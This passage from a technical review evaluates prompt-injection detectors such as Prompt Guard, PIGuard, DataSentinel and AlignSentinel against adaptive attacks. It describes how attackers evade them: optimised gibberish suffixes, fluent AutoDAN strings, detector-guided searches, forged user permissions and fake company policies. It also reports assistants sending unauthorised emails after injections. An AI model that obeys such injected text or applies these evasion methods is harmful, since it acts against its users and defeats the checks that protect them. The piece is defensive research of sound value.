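Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker the exact prompts and the parameters of both the agent and the detector. Optimising each string took about 30 minutes on one A100, a trivial cost for a theft and far below the budgets that Nasr and colleagues consider realistic. But each string was made for one injection in one known context. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't know what else the assistant will read, so they would have to find a string that works in many contexts, as Jahed and Alouani did for evasion.

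Access is harder to get than computing time. Anyone can compute gradients for a public detector such as Prompt Guard, but optimising against a probe also requires the language model's parameters, which the owners of most commercial models keep secret. If the model already follows the plain instruction, the attacker doesn't have to search for text that makes it comply, and needs gradients only from the detector.

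A suffix that works on an open detector may fail on a closed one. The suffix that halved the recall of Wen and colleagues' probe only lowered that of an early Protect AI detector from 62.5% to 60%. (These figures would fit a test of 40 injections, in which case the difference is a single injection.) Liang and colleagues' tokens transferred much better between embedding models, probably because those models were more alike than an activation probe and a text classifier are. Running two different kinds of detector can therefore help, provided the attacker doesn't have the parameters of both.

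### How strange the text looks

GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the score and takes no account of grammar, so its strings usually look like gibberish. A perplexity filter exploits this. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable each token is from the ones before it:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. The filter flags a text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It can't detect a plain injection, such as a request to praise tomatoes, because the injection is ordinary English. Zhan and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to pass all the original injections. At that threshold, the filter flagged 65% of the injections with GCG strings.

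Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short string of gibberish can go undetected in a long email. A text made of 25 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000 and 25 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 20 has a perplexity of about 447. In an email of 1,000 tokens, the same gibberish raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 23. A filter could score short passages separately, but it would then be more likely to flag order numbers, lists of names and sentences in other languages.

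In Liang and colleagues' attack, the later copies of the repeated tokens may have quite low perplexity, because a language model soon starts to predict the next repetition. A simple rule against long runs of the same word would be a better defence against this attack than a perplexity filter.

An attacker can also optimise for fluency. Zhan and colleagues used a version of AutoDAN that builds the string from left to right and prefers tokens that are likely to follow the ones before. The filter flagged 1% of these injections. End-to-end success against the filter was 76% on the Vicuna agent and 61% on the Llama agent, compared with 24% and 22% for GCG strings optimised without regard to the filter. Another version of AutoDAN, which generates new strings from successful earlier ones, worked poorly in this setting. Fluent text leaves the attacker fewer tokens to choose from, and it failed completely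 against Qin and colleagues' probes.

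## Injections written to look like ordinary text

An attacker can sometimes do without a suffix by writing an instruction that the document could plausibly contain, with no odd characters or suspicious wording. Whether that instruction is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user asked the assistant to do, and a detector given only the text has neither piece of information.

### One sentence from two senders

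Suppose a plant nursery employee has told her email assistant to answer routine questions from her manager. The manager writes, "Please reply with the dates of next week's deliveries", and the assistant should answer. Then a stranger who wants to know when the yard will be full of stock sends the same sentence. This is an injection, because she never asked the assistant to help strangers.

Both messages contain the same tokens, so they get the same embedding and the same score, and no threshold can flag one and pass the other. On a test set made up of such pairs, recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. A larger encoder or more training data can't change this, because the classifier still receives identical inputs with opposite labels.

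A threshold strict enough to block the stranger's request also blocks the manager's. If the manager sends 200 such requests a year and the stranger sends one, the operator blocks 200 legitimate requests to stop one attack. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gandalf the Red* that evaluations of defences often leave out this harm to legitimate users.

High recall on a test set can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of the injections in the set match legitimate messages word for word. A detector that passes those legitimate messages will also pass the matching injections, but it can still reach 90% recall by catching the rest. An attacker who knows this will send only matching injections, and the detector will catch none of them.

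Showing the detector the sender's address would separate these two messages, but an attacker may be able to forge the address or take over the manager's account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a more general result about the assistant itself. They consider two situations that look the same to the assistant when it has to decide. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is inappropriate. If the assistant acts with probability p, it must do so in both, so:

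P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses in the legitimate case) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of at least one half. The proof applies only when two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that an assistant can tell them apart through verification, for instance by asking the user or checking a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity. The "always" in their title depends on a prediction that assistants will keep meeting claims they can't verify. A detector that reads only the text has less information than the assistant, so more situations look the same to it.

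### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differ only in one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and in the other, the sender says that an automatic reply would be fine. With the first version counted as the attack, Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.59, both close to random guessing.

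These texts do differ, so the result isn't an example of the impossibility just described. Someone could train a detector to recognise claims of permission, but it still couldn't distinguish the false claims from the true ones, and some are true in a real office.

The user's request affected the assistant's behaviour far more than the false claim did. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. When the user had asked for replies, it correctly sent an email in over 97% of cases, with or without the claim. Because the same email can lead to a violation or to correct behaviour depending on the user's request, it has no fixed label for a detector to learn.

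### Search guided by the detector's score

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), evolutionary search and human attackers. They chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence, and the success rate exceeded 90% for most defences.

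Four of the twelve defences are detectors: Prompt Guard, Protect AI's model, PIGuard (a fine-tuned encoder designed to reduce over-defence) and Model Armor (a commercial product from Google). Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools for office tasks, travel and Slack messaging. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so the figures are end-to-end success rates.

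The search doesn't use gradients. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads some of the earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new candidates at a time. The program places each candidate in the output of one of the agent's tools, runs the whole system, and reports the detector's score and verdict and what the agent did. A second language model rates the attempt from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best texts for the next round. Each search could make up to 800 queries.

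| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39.2% |

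Nasr and colleagues write that the search exceeded 90% against Prompt Guard, Protect AI and Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, but their detailed results show exactly 90% for two of these detectors. The medians exclude cases where the search failed.

Static tests can be misleading, most clearly for PIGuard, which stopped every copy of AgentDojo's standard attack but failed against the search in 71% of cases. The standard attack never worked on the GPT-5 Mini agent, even without a detector, so a static test could not have measured any detector's contribution. The search succeeded against the same undefended agent in 75% of cases. Model Armor and PIGuard lowered that rate noticeably, but Prompt Guard left it unchanged. The rate for Protect AI was higher, but Nasr and colleagues excluded some tasks for this detector because it had mistaken the secret that the attacker wanted for an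 attack and removed it, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task. In one that passed Protect AI's detector, a supposed company policy required the assistant to delete a file whenever it moved a calendar appointment. Companies do have such rules, and Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors can't flag texts like this, especially out of context, without producing many more false positives. The search also tried encodings, other languages and imitation system logs, so its success rates don't measure ordinary-looking text alone.

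Nasr and colleagues add that the detectors' false-positive rates are already higher than those of other defences, but the table they cite for this gives utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Utility measures false positives only indirectly, because a task can fail when the detector blocks harmless text that the agent needs, but also for other reasons. The percentages fit a total of 97 tasks. On that count, the Gemini agent completed 72 tasks without a detector, 70 with Prompt Guard, 57 with Model Armor and 38 with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard resisted attacks better, but with it the agent lost almost half of the tasks it had completed without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether PIGuard's advantage would remain at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate.

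They also caution that the figures may not be comparable across the twelve defences, because they mostly tested each defence with its original procedure. However, they ran the same search against all four detectors on the same benchmark, except for the tasks excluded for Protect AI.

### Human attackers on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Participants wrote text that the platform inserted into a tool's output, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present. Participants could adapt by trial and error, but they lacked the knowledge of the defence that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an attacker has.

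Even so, the participants succeeded at least once in all 29 scenarios that the competition shared with the automated search, which succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counts as solved if any of up to several hundred people solved it, while the search had one run of 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best solved about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two solved fewer than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would considerably improve the search's results.

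The competition's results are weak evidence of how much each detector helped. In the Prompt Guard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it for five of six model settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Participants probably reused texts that had already worked in another challenge, since Prompt Guard can hardly have made the attacks more effective.

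The claim that participants defeated every challenge is also hard to reconcile with the 0.0% success rate for GPT-5 in the Protect AI challenge, both with and without the detector. There may have been so few successes that the rate rounded to zero. The competition's rules were also stricter than those for the search, since the agent had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

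In LLMail-Inject, the public contest whose emails Sekar and colleagues used to test ZEDD, participants knew more about the defences but received less feedback. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. A participant had to write an email that made an assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message also had to contain a figure from another email in the inbox.

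The organisers explained how every defence worked and pointed participants to the relevant papers and public model files. They did not reveal the assistant's system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. After each submission, participants learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the detector had let it through, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the recipient and content were correct. They did not see any scores or the assistant's replies, but failed attempts carried no penalty.

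Participants faced three detectors: Microsoft's Prompt Shield, the TaskTracker probe, and a language model the organisers prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection. Other levels used either spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the assistant can recognise it as data, or all the defences together.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions, or less than 1%, achieved the whole goal. About 180,000 went undetected, but this number includes every email at the spotlighting levels, which had no detector. The assistant called the email tool for 4% of the undetected submissions and about 19% of the detected ones. The organisers see this as a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the assistant. These figures probably overstate the trade-off, because spotlighting made tool calls rarer and some participants sent harmless emails to probe the detectors.

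A rate per submission includes every failed draft, although a real attacker may need only one success. The organisers therefore calculated, for each level, the share of attempting teams that eventually solved it. The first column of figures below shows this share for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded end to end | Average attempts before first success, all levels | Recall on collected first-phase attacks | False-positive rate on real work emails |
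|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% | 10.0% |

To measure recall, the organisers reran the detectors on 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call the tool. The judge flagged 99.4% of them, but nearly a third of the teams that attempted the hardest level got past it. Both results can hold because the collection contains attacks written against all the defences, while these teams wrote theirs specifically for the judge and kept trying until one worked.

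The false-positive rates come from 1,000 emails in the archive of the energy company Enron. For Prompt Shield and TaskTracker, the organisers used different thresholds for the recall test and the false-positive test, so the two columns don't describe a single setting. Prompt Shield raised no false alarms and might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold, so its last place may be partly due to the organisers' choice of threshold. Combining the defences stopped more teams, but a detector that flags one work email in ten would be hard to use in practice.

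For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, strengthened the assistant's instructions and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. No team then defeated the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini, although three did so at one level with the weaker Phi-3. Because the organisers made these changes together, we can't tell from the contest which one helped. The first version of Prompt Shield caught only 42.5% of the tool-calling attacks from this phase, while TaskTracker with Phi-3 caught 89.6%. TaskTracker takes the user's request into account, so it has some of the context that a text classifier lacks.

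Some winning emails did not look ordinary. The top teams often inserted special markers to make the assistant mistake part of the email for a new message from its user, and the organisers began removing these markers in the second phase. Other successful emails were entirely conversational. In one, the writer posed as a colleague who was in trouble with the boss and needed a forgotten confirmation sent at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that genuine emails also contain many instructions, which text classifiers may be unable to tell apart from injected ones.

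### How realistic the feedback is

The search by Nasr and colleagues gets 800 attempts and a detector score after each, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not get. They defend this setup by saying that they wanted to find out whether a defence is effective at all, not to measure how hard it is to break. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they want a test to reflect the strength of the defence instead of the limits of one attacker. They also point to the humans in their competition, who succeeded with limited information.

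This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a detector is robust, but the paper's success rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

However, the median successful search against the four detectors needed only 21 to 93 queries, depending on the detector and the agent. A real attacker usually lacks the feedback used in these searches, but can often recreate it by connecting a public detector to a similar assistant. The attacker can then run the search in private and send the victim only the finished email. Success then depends on whether an email written for one assistant also works on another.

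Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured this without a detector. In 150 scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails meant to make an assistant based on the same model send an unauthorised message. The attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario, with feedback on each. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails from the paired dataset. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The best emails, sent unchanged to assistants based on other models, succeeded 63.3% of the time with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

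The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker had received no feedback by then, but it had the assistant's system prompt and advice on which kinds of false claims tend to be believed. This suggests that a good strategy can replace much of the trial and error, at least when there is no detector.

Injections written without feedback succeed much more often on some models than on others. The LLMail-Inject organisers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on the techniques of successful contestants, without revising any that failed. With no detector in place, 90 of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4 Mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. Even the lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

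Defences have also become easier to study. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave the code of three defences to AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants worked out how each defence worked and wrote natural-language attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Detectors that read the user's request

If a detector fails for lack of context, a developer can try to supply it. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe an embedding-based detector that judges each sentence of a tool's output together with the user's request and the surrounding text. It represents sentence j by two vectors placed end to end:

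x_j = [φ(s_j), φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without s_j)]

Here q is the user's request, s is the whole output, s_j is the sentence and φ is a frozen embedding model. The first vector represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and the output together. A small network classifies the result, and the system removes flagged sentences before the agent reads the rest.

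A request for delivery dates now gets a different vector depending on whether the user asked for a summary or asked the assistant to answer questions. Requests from her manager and from a stranger are still hard to tell apart, because the detector's only information about the sender comes from the output's own text, which an attacker may have written.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The adaptive attack was AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites an injection based on how the defended agent behaves. All attack figures are end-to-end success rates.

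| Detector | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Context-aware detector | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The context-aware detector did better than the other three against the adaptive attack and reduced the agent's task completion less than PIGuard or Protect AI did. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with this detector, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 8.6% of cases. Without a detector, the agent completed 46.7%. With Protect AI's detector, it completed none, and 13.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

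However, AutoDojo seems to be a fairly weak attacker. Against the undefended agent on AgentDojo, it did worse than the fixed attack. It reached 16.0% against Protect AI's detector, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 81% to 94% against the same detector, depending on the agent. The agents and test cases differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who doesn't know the detector. The 8.0% may therefore be far below what an informed attacker could achieve.

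They also acknowledge a weakness that comes from removing text one sentence at a time. An attacker can put the instruction inside a sentence that the user needs, for example by asking the assistant to forward the delivery dates in the same sentence that lists them. The system must then either leave the instruction in or delete the dates.

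## Detectors built or retrained to withstand attack

Developers can train a detector on texts that previously got past it, or they can run an attack during training and keep adapting the attack as the detector changes. Both procedures are called "adversarial training", but they support very different claims.

### Stored attacks and attacks generated during training

Attacks collected against an old detector can't show where the retrained detector is weak. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 emails that evaded a detector by presenting the attacker's request as company policy. After training on them, the detector may catch nearly every email of this kind, but an attacker can then present the same request as a favour for a colleague, which none of the 1,000 emails did. The retrained TaskTracker probes had this problem because Jahed and Alouani had made the suffixes used for retraining against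 the old probes.

Nasr and colleagues attacked three language models that developers had hardened using attacks prepared in advance. For one of them, Meta SecAlign, the developers had reported an end-to-end attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Similarly, training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images failed once attackers adapted. Only optimising the alterations during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of alteration used.

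Generating attacks inside the loop amounts to a game between the developer and a simulated attacker. It has the form of a minimax problem:

min_θ { mean_x max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} [ miss(θ, x′) − α · fail(x′) ] + β · mean_z alarm(θ, z) }

Here θ is the detector's parameters, x is an injection in the training data, and z is a benign text. A(x) is the set of versions of x that the simulated attacker may use. The term miss(θ, x′) is large when the detector gives the altered injection x′ a low score, and fail(x′) is large when the language model doesn't do what the attacker wants. The inner maximum selects the version that best evades the detector while still working, and α sets the balance between these two aims.

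The term alarm(θ, z) is large when the detector gives a benign text a high score. Without this term, the developer could win the game by flagging everything. The weight β sets how much false alarms count. The outer minimum means that the developer chooses the parameters knowing that the attacker will respond with the best version available.

If the developer can solve this problem, the result is a strong guarantee. Let miss(θ, x′) be −log s(x′), where s is the detector's score, and let the threshold be 0.5. If the inner maximum for an injection is below log 2 (about 0.69), then every version in A(x) that the model fully obeys (fail(x′) = 0) must score above 0.5. The detector therefore flags all of these versions, including those nobody has written yet, which no collection of stored attacks can guarantee.

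The claim covers only the versions in A(x). For images, A(x) can be every picture whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small amount. Text has no comparable set, because an attacker may use any wording that makes the model obey. The developer also has to find the true maximum, which a weak search underestimates. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches for text still unreliable.

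### DataSentinel and the known-answer test

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with a minimax game. The detector uses a language model and a known-answer test rather than embeddings, but it shows how such training works and what can go wrong. The system tells the model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows, which is the email or web page under suspicion. If the key is missing from the reply, the text probably contains another instruction, so the system flags it.

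With an ordinary language model, this test flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of injections from an optimised attack. DataSentinel improves the test by making the model easier to distract, so that an injected instruction reliably stops the model from repeating the key. In its version of the minimax problem, miss(θ, x′) is large when the model repeats the key despite an injection, and alarm(θ, z) is large when the model fails to repeat the key after a clean text.

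To save computing time, Liu, Jia and colleagues made A(x) very small. Their simulated attacker could change only a separator, a string of tokens between the original document and the injected instruction, and had to use the same separator for every document in a round. Each of the three rounds ran GCG for ten steps instead of the usual 500. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost $0.90 to rent. The researchers concede that limiting the attacker to a separator may weaken the attack.

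They then tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected texts built from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. It never missed more than 7% of the injections from any of nine published attacks, and it flagged almost no clean texts. The table compares it with other detectors on one of these attacks, which was optimised against the language model but not against the detectors. The figures are averages calculated from the separate results for the seven tasks.

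| Detector | False-positive rate | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen embeddings | 28% | 27% |
| Language model fine-tuned as a classifier | 72% | 34% |
| The same classifier, trained with the minimax game | 53% | 29% |
| Prompt Guard | 87% | 0% |
| Known-answer test, ordinary model | 7% | 9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The minimax game improved the ordinary classifier a little, but the classifier remained unusable. Most of DataSentinel's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from the known-answer test rather than the game. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the first three were trained on only 1,000 texts from a single summarisation dataset. The embedding classifier raised no false alarms on clean summarisation texts, but it flagged 73% of the clean texts from a hate-speech dataset. DataSentinel was trained on data from the same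 summarisation dataset but still worked on the other tasks.

Training with the game mattered more against attackers who knew the detector. Liu, Jia and colleagues wrote two such attacks by hand and optimised a third with access to everything except the secret key. They report that a version trained without the game did much worse, especially against the optimised attack. The full version missed at most 6% of the injections for six of the seven user tasks. For the seventh, sentiment analysis, it missed as many as 87% when the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis. In that case, the attacker doesn't need a new instruction and can alter the text so that the model gives the wrong answer. Liu, Jia and colleagues concluded that DataSentinel remains effective as long as the injected task differs from the user's.

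### How later researchers got past DataSentinel

Nasr and colleagues tested this conclusion with two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. They used reinforcement learning to write text that made the model perform one task when the user had asked for the other. The attack evaded DataSentinel in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence. In their example, the text redefines the user's task instead of openly replacing it. This text also lies outside the A(x) used in training, where the injected instruction itself never changed.

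*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic flaw. Its attack lowered the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, and the language model carried out the injected task in up to 88% of cases, though these two results may come from different settings. The attack required no optimisation and no access to the model's parameters.

The known-answer test works by letting the examined text influence the detector's behaviour, which also lets the attacker influence the result. Training the detector to be easier to distract increases that influence. A larger A(x) might help against new wordings, but it wouldn't easily solve this problem, because the detector works only if it can be distracted.

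One of the handwritten attacks in the original paper uses an idea similar to that of Choudhary and colleagues, but it had little success there. When developers report that their own attack failed, the cause may be the particular attack they wrote.

### AlignSentinel

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the detector's input instead of training it on optimised attacks. AlignSentinel sorts outside text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, text with a compatible instruction, and text with no instruction. It flags only the first class. Suppose the nursery employee asks her assistant how to store tulip bulbs over the summer. A web page instruction to keep the bulbs dry is compatible with her request, but an instruction to forward her supplier list conflicts with it.

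The detector is a probe on the language model's attention. When the model processes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each of them. AlignSentinel collects the weights from every token i in the outside text to every token j in the user's request. For each pair, the weights from all layers and heads form a vector z_ij. The simpler of two versions averages these vectors:

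z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ z_ij

Here |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens in the outside text and the request. A small neural network then classifies z̄. The other version passes each z_ij through part of the network before averaging, which preserves more detail about individual tokens. Neither version could tell the manager's message from the stranger's identical one, because the same request and the same text produce the same attention weights.

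Jia and colleagues tested the detectors on a benchmark they generated with GPT-4o. For indirect injections on Qwen3-8B, both versions of AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of attacks and flagged at most 1% of benign texts. Averaged over the benchmark's eight subject areas, DataSentinel missed about 16% and flagged about 14%. TaskTracker missed about 24% and flagged about 20%, even though the researchers had retrained it on the same data as AlignSentinel. They couldn't retrain DataSentinel because its training code isn't public, and it isn't designed to let compatible instructions through. Two of the researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

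AlignSentinel's claim to withstand an informed attacker rests on one further test. Jia and colleagues used GCG to optimise injections from another benchmark, aiming both to make the language model give the attacker's answer and to evade the detector. The results were:

| Language model | False-positive rate | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | Model obeys without a detector, before | Model obeys without a detector, after |
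|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 0% | 5% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 8% | 41% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 0% | 5% | 49% | 19% |

The false-positive rates didn't change during the attack. Jia and colleagues don't report an end-to-end success rate with the detector in place, but it can't exceed the evasion rate, so it was at most 5% to 8%. They conclude that an attacker can evade AlignSentinel only by making the injection much less effective.

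A weak search would also produce these numbers. The GCG search ran for only 50 steps per text, a tenth of the usual number. One of its two aims was to make the model obey the injections, but the model obeyed them less than half as often as before. GCG may have damaged wording that already worked without finding anything better. In the agent tests of Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, optimised strings made one agent far more likely to follow injections.

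The printed formula for the attack also appears to contain an error. The attacker minimises

CE(r, r′) + λ · (−log p)

where the first term measures the distance between the model's answer and the attacker's, and p is the detector's probability that the text contains a conflicting instruction. Minimising −log p raises p, which makes detection more likely. The text of the paper describes the opposite aim, so this may be only a misprint. If the code has the same sign, however, the attack was helping the detector.

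The error rates before the attack match those of AlignSentinel's simpler version, so the attack was probably run on that version. Jia and colleagues found the other version better on ordinary tests, but that doesn't show it resists attack better. The small rise in missed injections is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone attacks both versions with a longer search and a corrected formula.

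### A detector that follows a prompt through the layers

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that is harder to optimise against than a single direction in embedding space. Their detector, MTK, is designed to detect jailbreaks, not injections. It relies on the traces that a harmful request leaves in the model's activations, so it may miss the many injections that ask for nothing harmful.

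MTK compares a prompt with a fixed collection of reference prompts at each layer of the language model. It records where the nearest benign prompts rank among the prompt's neighbours and how these ranks change from layer to layer. Ordinary prompts tend to stay close to benign ones at every layer. A jailbreak often starts near openly harmful requests and moves towards benign prompts in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. An outlier detector trained only on benign prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks.

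On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 85% of jailbreaks under an attack adapted to it. Older detectors did far worse in the same study. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. An adapted attack reduced its recall to near zero, and the attack's end-to-end success rate was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

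The contrast is encouraging, but the attack method may explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues based their adaptive attacks on GCG, which relies on gradients. HiddenDetect's similarity score changes smoothly, so a gradient shows how to lower it. MTK's neighbour ranks change in jumps, so gradients are of little use against it. Much the same is true of the random forest in NeMo Guard, yet attackers evaded it by trial and error. MTK therefore also needs a test against a search that uses only scores or verdicts.

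### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers who train agents on collected attacks should collect as many as possible. The researchers ran two automated attackers based on reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small language models on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks. They saved every injection that worked and retrained the agents on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught an agent to copy its own actions from runs without injections, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

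They then tested each retrained agent on 40 new pairs of tasks with three attacks that weren't used in its training. Two of these attacks rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per pair. The last two columns give the end-to-end success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Agent and training method | Injections from RL-Hammer | Injections from PISmith | Success after training on RL-Hammer's | Success after training on PISmith's |
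|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 tasks against 11. The others differ by one or two tasks out of 40, and PISmith's collection for Llama was only 7% larger. These results are good reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks always gives a stronger defence, but they don't show that it usually gives a weaker one.

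Judging agents by attack success rates alone would also favour those that do very little, because an agent that stops whenever it meets an instruction is hard to hijack. After supervised training, the Llama agents finished only 15% to 16% of ordinary user tasks with no attack present, compared with 40% before.

He, Wang and colleagues think the larger collection helped so little because many of its attacks repeated the same few techniques. Rewarding an attacker for each success does not push it toward new techniques once one works. RL-Hammer could also reward variety, measured by shared words or by the distance between embeddings, but its developers found that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Two injections can therefore have distant embeddings and still use the same technique, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished.

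To better measure how varied the attacks were, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques. Another language model then rated how well these techniques explained attacks from a separate collection, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds.

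PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers haven't checked the ratings against human judgement and don't claim repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

Other automated attackers also reuse a few techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of the successful attacks by AutoDojo, the program that Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik used to test their context-aware detector. A detector that AutoDojo rarely beats may therefore be able to handle only those few techniques.

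### What carries over from agents to detectors

Repeated attacks in the training data are probably a problem for detectors too. A detector trained on 7,000 versions of one technique has few examples of other techniques to learn from, and a test set made the same way won't reveal this weakness. Developers should count distinct techniques as well as texts, but embedding distance is a poor way to count techniques.

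PIPETTE trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The resulting agents resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test pairs. These rates don't apply to a text classifier, which has no actions to check and so can't learn this defence.

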